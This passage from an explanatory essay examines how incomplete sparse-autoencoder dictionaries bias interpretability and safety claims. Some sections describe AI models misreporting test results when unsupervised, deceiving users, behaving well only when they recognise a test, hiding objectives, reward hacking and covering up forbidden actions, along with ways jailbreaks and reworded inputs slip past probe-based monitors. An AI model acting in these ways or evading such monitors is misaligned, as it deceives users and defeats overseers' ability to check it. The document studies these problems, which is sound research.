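The curvature term $s$, which they call the Stein residual, arises when the regression's slope across prompts differs from the model's average local slope. The omitted-variable term $c$ arises when other parts of the activation vary along with the unit and the intervention leaves them alone. The edit-gradient covariance $v$ arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it vary together. Guo and colleagues give a small example of each:

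| Activation | Output | Intervention | $\rho$ | $\alpha$ | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | Curvature |
| Two coordinates that are always equal | The second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | Omitted variable |
| 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Edit-gradient covariance |

In the last row, the edit is largest where the output is most sensitive. The edit is −2 and the gradient is 1 when the activation is 2, and both are zero when the activation is 0. Multiplying the average edit by the average gradient therefore gives only half the effect.

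Guo and colleagues then measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one public dictionary per model. The eleven tasks included recalling capital cities, finding antonyms and adding numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They used 7,063 prompts to choose units and another 1,755 to measure effects.

For units that a statistical test selected as important for predicting the output, the median attribution was 2.8 to 4.6% as large as the probe coefficient, depending on the model. Noise in the coefficients can't explain this. In simulations where the coefficients differed from the attributions only by noise, all 20,000 simulated medians were higher than the observed one in every model.

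They also checked the attributions against interventions. They chose 380 pairs of a unit and a task for their large coefficients and measured the effect of a small steering step. In every pair, the attribution was closer to the measured effect than the coefficient was. The median coefficient was about 130 to 400 times too large. When setting a single unit to zero changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe.

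The probe scored below the 50% expected from guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe used only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for units that were never active there. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, it predicted little or no change for about 30 to 37% of the selected pairs even though the attribution was not negligible. In Llama-3.1-8B this happened for only 4%, but the probe still scored 35%.

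Gradient attribution is also often inaccurate for large interventions. When the researchers added five times a unit's maximum activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 65 to 74% of the pairs chosen by the statistical test. To find the effect of a large intervention, a researcher has to run the model.

Guo and colleagues chose an illustrative prompt after seeing the main results. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the unit that the statistical test ranked first barely changed that probability, while removing the unit ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

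### What their omitted-variable term covers

Gaps this large don't contradict the result that a regression and an experiment give the same number, because that result applies to a linear model and a regression that includes all units together and uses the dictionary's training data. Guo and colleagues studied nonlinear models and regressed on one unit at a time, at one token position, in small groups of similar prompts.

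The units were severely correlated. The estimates imply that, for a typical unit, the directions of the other active units predict about 99% of the variance in how far the activation points along that unit. A probe on a single unit therefore picks up the effects of many others, which an intervention avoids. Much of the measured gap is the kind of bias that interventions correct.

Their omitted-variable term covers parts of the activation that vary with the probe's reading but that the intervention doesn't change. It also covers token positions that the intervention changes but the probe doesn't read. When the researchers zeroed units in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the effects at unread positions were the largest part of the gap, at 37 to 45% of the summed sizes of the terms.

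None of this measures concepts that lack a unit. Guo and colleagues treat the intervention's effect as the correct answer and leave the reconstruction error in place throughout. Their method would work perfectly for a pure weapon direction in the refusal example. The probe would give 1.05, the attribution would be zero, and the omitted-variable term would account for the whole difference. For the mixed weapons unit, however, the attribution is already 1.05. That figure includes the share of intent, and the method treats it as correct, so it can't detect that share as an error.

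Their evidence supports choosing units for an intervention by attribution. In their tests on new prompts, sets chosen this way had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, in every combination of model and task. Someone can use such a unit to change the output without knowing what it contains, but explaining the output also requires the unit's label to be right.

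### Error nodes in circuit graphs

A circuit graph shows how units in different layers affect one another and the output. Because no dictionary reproduces the activations perfectly, researchers often add the reconstruction error to the graph as a separate node. Marks and colleagues did this for every activation they analysed in Pythia-70M. The errors made up 1 to 15% of the activations' variance, and the team estimated the effects of errors and units in the same way.

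One of their tasks was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "is" after "The teacher". They measured how much of the model's performance a circuit could reproduce when everything outside it was fixed at its average. Fewer than 100 nodes reproduced most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 individual neurons to reproduce half. But the errors, the small part of the variance that the dictionaries missed, had a large effect on behaviour. Removing the errors in the residual stream, the main activation passed from layer to layer, severely disrupted the model, while removing those in the other components did less damage.

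Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed Anthropic's version, attribution graphs, in *Circuit Tracing*. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the outputs of the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Each unit reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoders had 10 million units for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with average reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7% respectively.

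Without correction for these errors, the small model's transcoder predicted the same next token as the model on half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the errors back for each prompt they analyse, so that the graph's output matches the model's exactly. An error node affects other nodes but has no inputs, because nothing in the graph explains where the error came from. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* also calculates the direct effects of error nodes.

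Two scores measure how much of a graph the errors account for. Completeness is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from units and tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter, counting only influence that can be traced through the graph from the prompt to the output. One example graph for the 18-layer model had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

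Ameisen and colleagues attribute the unexplained part partly to dictionaries too small to have a unit for every concept. Sometimes this part hides the whole mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a user's request, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, for a macro that searches for passwords. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the units related to refusal.

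That failure is at least visible. An omitted concept inside a unit produces a tidier graph. In the refusal example, the average score on requests that mention a weapon is 1.20. Two possible dictionaries divide this total differently:

| Part of the explanation | Pure weapons unit | Mixed weapons unit |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons unit | 0 | 1.05 |
| Decoder bias | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Reconstruction error, on average | 1.05 | 0 |

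The dictionary with the pure unit gives weapons the right credit but leaves a large effect unexplained. The dictionary with the mixed unit reconstructs the activations better. Marks and colleagues noticed that better dictionaries tended to assign less of the total effect to error nodes, and suggested that this share could measure dictionary quality, which would rate the mixed dictionary higher.

Graphs of individual prompts are more informative than averages. With the mixed unit, the error node's effect averages 1.44 in absolute value, which is larger than the unit's effect. A researcher would see that something important is missing from each graph. But the error node, like the regression's residuals, wouldn't show that the unit's 1.05 belongs to the missing concept.

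Testing the graph by experiment doesn't reveal the mixture either. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one unit on another in their graphs with the effect of removing the first unit from the model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also compared the whole patterns of predicted and actual changes after an intervention. The cosine similarity was about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

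These tests can show that a graph gets the model's mechanism wrong, but not that a label is wrong, because the graph and the experiment use the same unit direction. For the mixed weapons unit, the graph would predict a fall of 1.05 and the experiment would confirm it. Ameisen and colleagues call the gap between a unit's label and what it represents another major source of error, since their labels are usually too coarse to predict exactly when a unit is active.

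### When good reconstruction does not bring control

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tests whether a dictionary with a small reconstruction error gives researchers better control over a model. It uses AION-1, a model trained on more than 200 million astronomical objects. One of the model's inputs is a map that marks where a survey's software detected a source in an image. Shifting the map by 25 pixels while leaving the image unchanged lowered the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by a median of 79%.

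Kendiukhov tried to reverse the damage by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. The simplest vector was the average activation with correct maps minus the average with shifted maps. It restored 64.3% of the lost brightness, compared with 13.4% for a random vector of the same length.

For comparison, Kendiukhov trained 15 sparse autoencoders with different widths, numbers of active units and random seeds, and built a vector from the units in each that responded most selectively to correct maps. All 15 vectors did better than the random one, but only two did better than the simple difference. Some of the results were:

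| Width | Active units | Variance left unexplained | Brightness restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 64 | 2.3% | 53.5% |
| 8,192 | 32 (three seeds) | 3.1–3.2% | 26.0–34.2% |
| 2,048 | 32 (three seeds) | 4.9% | 45.5–63.9% |
| 32,768 | 16 | 6.7% | 74.7% |

The dictionary that gave the most control had the worst reconstruction of the 15. Across all 15, unexplained variance and restored brightness had a correlation of 0.33, so worse reconstruction went with slightly more control, though 15 dictionaries are too few to rule out chance. The three dictionaries of width 2,048 with 32 active units reconstructed equally well, yet their results differed by 18 percentage points. Anyone who trained only one of them could have reached a quite different conclusion about the method.

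The study doesn't show that omitted concepts caused the poor results, because nobody knows AION-1's true concepts. It also covers only one layer of one model. Kendiukhov chose units by how differently they activated with correct and shifted maps, a kind of observational evidence that Guo and colleagues found unreliable. Choosing units by their measured effects might have given the dictionaries more control.

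The simple difference also had the advantage that the galaxies' other properties cancelled out of the average, because Kendiukhov changed only the map and kept each image the same. A researcher could do the same for weapons by averaging the difference in activation over pairs of requests that differ only in whether they mention a weapon. If the user's intent stayed the same within each pair, this average would be the pure weapon direction in the refusal example, and removing it would leave the score unchanged.

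## What claims about a model's safety can rest on an incomplete dictionary

A wrongly labelled unit does little harm while researchers are only exploring a model, but it matters more when a developer cites the unit as evidence that the model is safe to release. The harm from a missing concept then depends on the developer's claim, which might be that a concept causes a behaviour, that suppressing a unit removes the behaviour, that something dangerous is absent, or that a unit will give warning.

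### "This concept drives the behaviour"

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model refuses dangerous requests because it detects harmful intent, but the model actually responds only to suspicious wording, which adds 3 to its refusal score. Suspicious wording occurs in 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. If the dictionary has a unit for intent but none for suspicious wording, the allocation coefficient is $0.80 - 0.05 = 0.75$. A regression would then attribute $3 \times 0.75 = 2.25$ to the intent unit, and an experiment that removed the unit would give the same figure.

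This reverses the earlier refusal example, and here the error is dangerous. A fifth of the harmful requests have ordinary wording and a refusal score of zero, yet the explanation suggests that the safeguard depends on the user's purpose.

The experiment supports only a claim about the unit's direction, whatever its label. To test the label, the developer could compare pairs of requests with the same wording but different purposes. Both requests in each pair would get the same score, so the developer would have to give up the explanation.

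### "Suppressing this unit removes the behaviour"

Engineers can check whether suppressing a unit stops a behaviour, but the behaviour may return under conditions they didn't test if the dictionary lacks a concept that also causes it. Suppose a model misreports its test results either when it has a deadline or when it expects nobody to check its work. The dictionary has a unit for deadlines but none for the lack of checking. Engineers set the deadline unit to zero and give the model 500 supervised tasks with deadlines, and every report is accurate. When the model later works unsupervised, it misreports again.

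If the 500 tasks were a fair sample of the model's future work, the absence of failures would put the failure rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, regardless of the dictionary. But the sample left out unsupervised work, which the engineers might have thought to include if they'd had a complete dictionary.

Suppression can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the deadline unit partly represents a concept missing from the dictionary, such as "test results", setting it to zero may make the model say less about its results in general, so that accurate reports of failure become rarer along with false reports. Engineers will notice this only if they look for changes other than the drop in false reports.

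### "No unit for deception is active, so there is none"

This inference assumes that the dictionary has a unit for the relevant kind of deception and that the unit is active whenever the model deceives. A dictionary that is missing the concept has no such unit, and even if the unit exists, absorption can keep it from activating.

Some made-up numbers show how much an inactive dictionary is worth. Suppose an auditor sees a 10% chance that a model deceives its users on a certain task. The chance that the dictionary has a suitable unit is 60%, about the share of London boroughs with a unit in the largest Sonnet dictionary. If the unit exists, it is active on 90% of deceptive answers and on no honest ones. The auditor examines one answer and finds nothing. If the model is deceptive, the chance of finding nothing is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.46$, so the probability of deception falls to

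$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.46}{0.10 \times 0.46 + 0.90} \approx 4.9\% .$$

Examining a thousand answers lowers the probability only to 4.3%, because if the dictionary lacks the unit, it can't be active in any of them. If there were a 95% chance that the unit exists, the same answers would lower the probability to about 0.6%. A single answer in which the unit was active would settle the matter, however incomplete the rest of the dictionary was.

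Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the same asymmetry in a post quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026). He is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". In the example, "little" is fair at 60% coverage and too pessimistic at 95%, but nobody knows the coverage for deception. Templeton and colleagues could estimate coverage for boroughs because they had a list of boroughs, and there is no list of the ways a model might deceive.

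A good overall score for a dictionary doesn't show what share of the model's concepts it captures. Researchers often insert a dictionary's reconstruction into the model and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that a dictionary might capture only 50% or even 10% of a model's concepts and still raise the prediction loss by a small fraction of a unit. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries usually made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. The estimate extrapolates from a general scaling curve, and Nanda replied that the right curve for a given model is hard to find.

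A positive finding also doesn't establish that the model is being deceptive, since a real unit for deception may be active on a detective story. Templeton and colleagues found units related to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Claude 3 Sonnet, and changing these units influenced the model's outputs. They cautioned against reading too much into the units' existence, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The auditor's assumption that the unit is never active on honest answers is therefore optimistic.

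### "This unit is a reliable alarm"

A unit from an incomplete dictionary can work as an alarm without explaining the model's behaviour. If mentions of weapons correlate with harmful intent, a weapons unit can flag suspicious requests even though those mentions don't affect whether the model refuses. Omitted-variable bias doesn't undermine this use as long as the correlation holds.

In the original sample of 1,000 requests, the alarm would flag the 100 that mention a weapon. Of these, 40 are harmful, and the alarm would miss another 45 harmful requests. With the same unit and model, the alarm would also flag 100 requests in a sample of 1,000 history questions if 100 of them mentioned a weapon. But only two of the flagged requests would be harmful, and the alarm would miss nine of the 11 harmful requests in the sample.

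A mixed unit makes such a failure harder to foresee, because its label describes only part of what activates it. People who want to get past a safeguard will also look for inputs on which the alarm's correlations fail, for example by avoiding the word "rifle" once they learn that it triggers the alarm.

### Why concepts that matter for safety are exposed

Missing concepts are a bigger problem for explanations about safety than for other explanations, for three reasons. Ordinary web text contains few examples of a model planning to mislead its operators, so a dictionary trained on it may have no unit for that concept. Dangerous requests share their vocabulary with chemistry lessons, crime novels and news reports, so if the dictionary has no unit for such requests, the concept can be mixed into many units for other topics. Safety also depends on how a model handles inputs such as new attacks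 and unusual situations, which are often unlike the inputs researchers used to train and label the dictionary.

Researchers can partly control what the dictionary misses by training it on the model's own conversations or adding examples of the behaviour they worry about. That only helps with behaviour they have thought of, and experiments at Google DeepMind suggest it may not be enough even then.

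### Detecting harmful intent

In these experiments, reported in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether dictionaries could help with a task that people care about for its own sake. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and compared classifiers built on a dictionary's units with an ordinary linear probe trained directly on the model's activations.

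The training prompts combined harmful requests from one public dataset with ordinary instructions from another. The researchers added jailbreaks, wording meant to get past a model's safeguards, to some of the harmful requests. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The test for generalisation used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and ways of making harmless prompts look harmful that were not used in training.

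They expected the dictionary to do best on these unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that relies on a few clean concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that can use the whole activation.

The linear probe instead did better on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) above 0.999. Classifiers based on a single unit couldn't fit the training data. Classifiers that combined about 20 units could, and they did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

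One experiment comes close to a test of omission. The researchers trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original activation, so the probe could not use anything in the reconstruction error. The table gives the resulting loss in AUC.

| Dictionary | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
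| Further trained on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original dictionary, the probe would rank about one pair in twenty wrongly on unfamiliar prompts, compared with less than one in a thousand for a probe on the full activation. On familiar prompts, the two probes differ little. The decoder formula would predict this pattern if intent lacked a unit, because the reconstruction would contain only as much intent as the active units predict. The probe would then work well enough while the usual correlations hold, but poorly once a new jailbreak breaks them.

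But Smith and colleagues list missing directions as only one possible cause of the dictionary's poor results. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, the dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or it may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal. They guess that several of these explanations are true at once.

The researchers also tried to improve the dictionary. Further training on chat conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe, so the training text does matter. But adding the probe's own training prompts to that text made no significant difference. Neither did resetting some of the units at random, which they tried in case other concepts already occupied them all. If harmful intent lacked a unit only because such prompts were rare, or because there was no room for it, these two changes should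 have helped. The measurements were noisy, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement.

Smith and colleagues also used the dictionary to clean the data, which helped the linear probe they were comparing it with. One of the best units for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It separated them well because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Without this discovery, the linear probe would presumably have learned to rely on question marks too. A probe needs no dictionary, but it can still fail to distinguish two concepts that occur together in its training data.

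Samuel Marks of Anthropic, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that experiments of this kind don't test whether a dictionary is complete. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not give classifiers that generalise much better than an ordinary probe. Nanda replied that slightly worse results than the probe's would have been acceptable, but that a large gap implies the dictionaries didn't find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the dictionaries are bad.

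Marks is right about the classifiers that use a few units, since their failure has too many possible explanations. The probe on the reconstruction is harder to dismiss, because a dictionary that reproduced the activations perfectly would have shown no loss. The probe detects missing information, though, which doesn't necessarily mean a missing unit.

### Classifiers for 113 concepts

Harmful intent might just be an unlucky choice of concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a basketball player's name or a front-page headline. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments with Llama-3.1-8B.

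The study tested whether adding dictionary-based classifiers to five standard methods would help a practitioner. For each task, it selected the method that did best on one set of examples and scored that method on another. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose a dictionary for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding dictionaries also didn't improve the average score when data were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other. In direct comparisons, logistic regression did better than the dictionary when some training labels were wrong or when the test examples differed from the training examples.

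The clearest failure of an alarm comes from a task of detecting the phrase "living room" in sentences. One unit, labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, so the label was accurate for the text on which people had examined the unit. On French translations the AUC was 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the unit was more active on the English version than on any other, and the French version did not activate it at all.

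Kantamneni and colleagues first suspected that the classifier depended on irrelevant units. Keeping only the most relevant of its eight units raised the AUC on the French sentences by just 0.024, so most of the problem was in that unit.

None of this directly tests omission, but the effect of dictionary width provides some indirect evidence. Width made little difference to classification between about 16,000 and a million units, while a higher L0 helped. If missing units were the main obstacle, wider dictionaries should have done better. But many of the 113 concepts are fairly common, a classifier could combine up to 128 units to approximate a missing one, and absorption may cancel some of the benefit of width. The result is therefore weak evidence about a concept as rare as deliberate deception.

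The researchers also warn that classification is only a stand-in for usefulness, and that even a model's "true" concepts might give a classifier only a mild advantage. Their results depended heavily on the strength of the baselines. When they let the dictionary use every token of a text instead of only the last one, it beat the standard methods on 19.6% of 60 tasks, up from 2.2%. When the standard methods could use every token too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

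### Audits and evaluation awareness

An auditor usually doesn't know in advance which concept to look for. In 2025, Marks and other researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams of auditors search for it without knowing what it was. Most teams found it. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed the best technique, but Marks later reported that semantic search, which retrieves texts by their meaning, was a good alternative. Marks took this mainly as a sign that understanding a model's training data without interpretability is easier than the team had realised.

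Finding one planted objective shows that the dictionary had units good enough for that objective, but not how often a dictionary would fail. To measure the failure rate, researchers would have to plant many objectives, including some built on rare concepts, or delete the helpful units and retrain the dictionary before a new team looks for the objective.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, poses a different problem, because a model that behaves well only during tests would still pass them. Anthropic studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by weakening internal representations connected with suspecting a test and checking whether the model then behaved worse, which it did in some cases. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named this study as an influence on how DeepMind's team now approaches interpretability.

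An omitted concept could distort the result of such an experiment in either direction. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is 2 times "this would cause harm", and awareness of a test has no effect. Safety tests contain harmful scenarios far more often than ordinary work does, so if harm has no unit of its own, a unit for "this is a test" might contain a 0.3 share of harm. Removing that unit would lower the tendency to refuse by 0.6, and the model would behave worse even though awareness of the test had not affected its behaviour. Conversely, if the reconstruction error contains some of the awareness, the model may still recognise the test after the unit is removed, and unchanged behaviour would be weak evidence of good character. Giving the model the same scenario with and without signs of a test would help to separate the effect of awareness from that of harm.

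In its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a method that doesn't rely on a list of units. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude took a situation to be a test without saying so, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. They note that the training explicitly rewards only good reconstruction, not faithful descriptions.

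### Finding unknown concepts and acting on known ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, offer a way to reconcile the failures of dictionaries with their successes. In the tasks where dictionaries do badly, such as detecting harmful intent or steering a model towards a given topic, someone specifies the concept beforehand. Dictionaries do better when the task is to find the concept, as when a researcher asks which properties of a headline attract readers.

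They attribute the failures to the reconstruction containing less information than the activation, which puts a classifier that is given only the reconstruction at a disadvantage. People who already know the concept also have other good tools, including asking the model. Those tools are much less helpful to someone who needs a list of candidate concepts.

Anthropic's work on how a model writes a rhyming couplet provides one example. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A unit for "rabbit" was already active right after the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and intervention experiments confirmed it. The conclusion depended on having a narrow enough unit. Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that if a smaller dictionary had merged "rabbit" into a unit for all animals, it would have been hard to tell planning from improvisation.

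Researchers can also use unreliable units for discovery, because once they have named a concept, they no longer need the unit. They can label the texts for the concept directly and check whether it predicts the outcome. This second check isn't available when an unreliable unit is used as an alarm.

This check is good at catching mislabelled units, but it doesn't remove omitted-variable bias. In the example with suspicious wording, researchers who labelled each request as harmful or harmless in intent would again find a difference of 2.25 between the two groups, although intent has no effect on refusal. No check can recover a concept that was never on the list. Discovery with an incomplete dictionary can therefore support the claim that a model has a certain problem, but not the claim that it has no others.

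Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge that dictionaries may yet become good at acting on known concepts, and that some researchers consider this more important than discovering unknown ones. The two tasks are hard to separate in safety work, because a developer who discovers a problem will usually want to monitor or remove it. The distinction suggests using a dictionary to find the concept and a probe, trained on labelled examples, to detect it from then on.

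Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's value to finding unexpected problems, and more to controlling what a model relies on when no available data separate the good concept from the bad one. The classifier of professors and nurses is the main example. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, which makes the success less impressive. Missing concepts are a serious problem when controlling what a model relies on, because any gender information mixed into a unit that seems to represent profession stays in the classifier.

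Marks suggests that much of the disappointment with dictionaries comes from people who hoped for "enumerative safety", a plan to establish that a model is safe by examining an exhaustive and accurate list of its concepts. An incomplete dictionary damages this plan more directly than any other, because the plan relies on claims that the model lacks certain concepts. Marks never expected such a list, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should be useful already.

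### What developers rely on

The DeepMind team reduced its work on dictionaries after the study of harmful intent and similar results elsewhere, though it kept them as a tool for exploring data and puzzling behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that by December 2025 the team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems where it could measure progress directly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from June, still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and introduces a version that averages over a turn of conversation.

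Developers have mostly turned to probes to detect known dangers. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a research roundup, describes probes at Anthropic for detecting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and probes at Google DeepMind for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. At DeepMind, existing jailbreaks still got past every method more than 1% of the time. Both systems are designed to detect misuse by people, not misaligned behaviour by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) extends probes to misaligned behaviour, with detectors for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

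In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. For years its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's written reasoning may reveal less in future. The team also has to investigate real incidents, including attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking".

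Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms is difficult to achieve and that translating activations into text is more tractable. Monitors based on such translations already run in Anthropic's products, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute writes in *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

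Replacing a list of units with a written description removes the fixed width, but a description of limited length still leaves things out. If it mentions weapons but omits intent, the copy of the model that reconstructs the activation does best, on average, by adding as much intent as usually accompanies weapons. The reconstruction can therefore be good even when the description omits the one concept an auditor needed to know about.

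## How to bound the effect of concepts that are missing

A researcher can calculate how strong a missing concept would have to be to overturn a finding, even though nobody can list the concepts a dictionary lacks. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. In an early example from 1959, Jerome Cornfield and others considered whether a hidden trait caused both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. If smoking did not cause lung cancer, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain this difference, and nobody knew of such a trait.

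### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed a version for linear regression. They rewrote the omitted-variable formula in terms of shares of variance, so that nobody has to decide on what scale to measure a variable they have never seen. For the coefficient of one unit,

$$\text{bias}^2 = R_y^2 \cdot \frac{R_u^2}{1 - R_u^2} \cdot \frac{V_y}{V_u} .$$

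Here $V_y$ is the variance of the outcome that the included units together leave unexplained, and $R_y^2$ is the share of that variance that the omitted concept would explain. Similarly, $V_u$ is the variance of the unit's activation that the other included units leave unexplained, and $R_u^2$ is the share of that variance that the omitted concept would explain. A researcher can measure $V_y$ and $V_u$ but has to guess $R_y^2$ and $R_u^2$.

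The robustness value is the size that both shares would need to have, if they were equal, to bring the coefficient to zero. Let $R^2$ be the share of the outcome's remaining variance that the unit itself explains once the other units are in the regression, and let $f^2 = R^2/(1-R^2)$. Then

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right).$$

For a unit with an $R^2$ of 0.04, $f^2$ is 0.0417 and the robustness value is about 0.18. A missing concept could erase the result if it explained 18% of the remaining variance of both the unit and the outcome, but not if it explained less than that of each.

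More data of the same kind does not raise the robustness value, because $f$ is the coefficient's t-statistic divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom (roughly the sample size). In a regression on a million tokens, a unit can have a t-statistic of 10, which is highly significant by the usual standards, but a robustness value of only 1%.

In the refusal example, mentions of weapons explain 14% of the variance in the score, so the robustness value is 33%. This rules out any missing concept that explains less than 33% of the variance in both weapon mentions and the score. Few people would expect a single concept to explain a third of both, but one that exceeds 33% for only one of them can still account for the whole coefficient. Harmful intent does so even though it explains only 14% of the variance in weapon mentions, because it explains all of the remaining variation in the score.

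Cinelli and Hazlett therefore recommend also reporting the unit's $R^2$. This is the share of the unit's variation that an omitted variable would need to explain to erase the result, if it also explained all the remaining variation in the outcome. For weapons the figure is 14%, exactly the share that intent explains. Assuming that the omitted variable explains all the remaining variation is extreme, but it is a sensible default for language models because the input fixes their scores. Whatever the units leave unexplained must come from missing concepts or a wrongly shaped regression, since there is no random noise.

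When the encoder mixes concepts, the unit's share is harder to guess. If the weapons unit also responds to intent, with the 0.82 share calculated earlier, intent explains 60% of the variance in the unit's activation instead of 14%. Someone judging from the unit's label would badly underestimate its overlap with intent.

### A bound that uses the reconstruction error

The formula also covers intervention attribution when the output is linear and the decoder is a least-squares fit, because the effect of removing a unit then equals its regression coefficient. In that case, the part of the output that the units leave unexplained is $g \cdot e$, the effect of the reconstruction error, which a researcher can calculate for every token. Even if missing concepts account for all of it, the bias in a unit's effect per unit of activation is at most

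$$\sqrt{\frac{R_u^2}{1-R_u^2}} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{sd}(g \cdot e)}{\sqrt{V_u}} .$$

In the refusal example, the two standard deviations are 0.775 and 0.3. With intent's share at 14%, the bound is 1.05, which equals the actual bias. This application of the bound to decoders is new. Like the equality, it requires all the units and the data the dictionary was trained on.

Literature searches found no published robustness values for dictionary units, so using them this way is a proposal. The nearest application is in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026), which bounds how much worse a model could perform on new data because its numerical representation of a text loses some of the information in it. Replacing the representation with a list of unit activations would give a similar bound for a predictor built on a dictionary.

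Interpretability papers seldom state the assumption that such an analysis would test. Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call it feature completeness, meaning that the dictionary captures every concept that affects the behaviour. They examined ten papers, two on dictionaries and a third on the related transcoders, and found no section setting out such assumptions. They report the same for another 30, but their coders read only the abstracts and publication details of those, which were unlikely to reveal such a section. Lin and Liu ask authors to show how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed, and a robustness value would do that for feature completeness.

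### Judging how strong a missing concept could be

A robustness value of 18% is useful only if you can judge whether a missing concept might be that strong. Cinelli and Hazlett's running example is a study of whether people injured in attacks on their villages in Darfur became more or less favourable to peace. Injured people scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace that runs from 0 to 1. A critic might object that people in village centres were injured more often and already held different views. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the index by about 0.39 to explain the whole result, which is hard to believe in small, fairly uniform villages.

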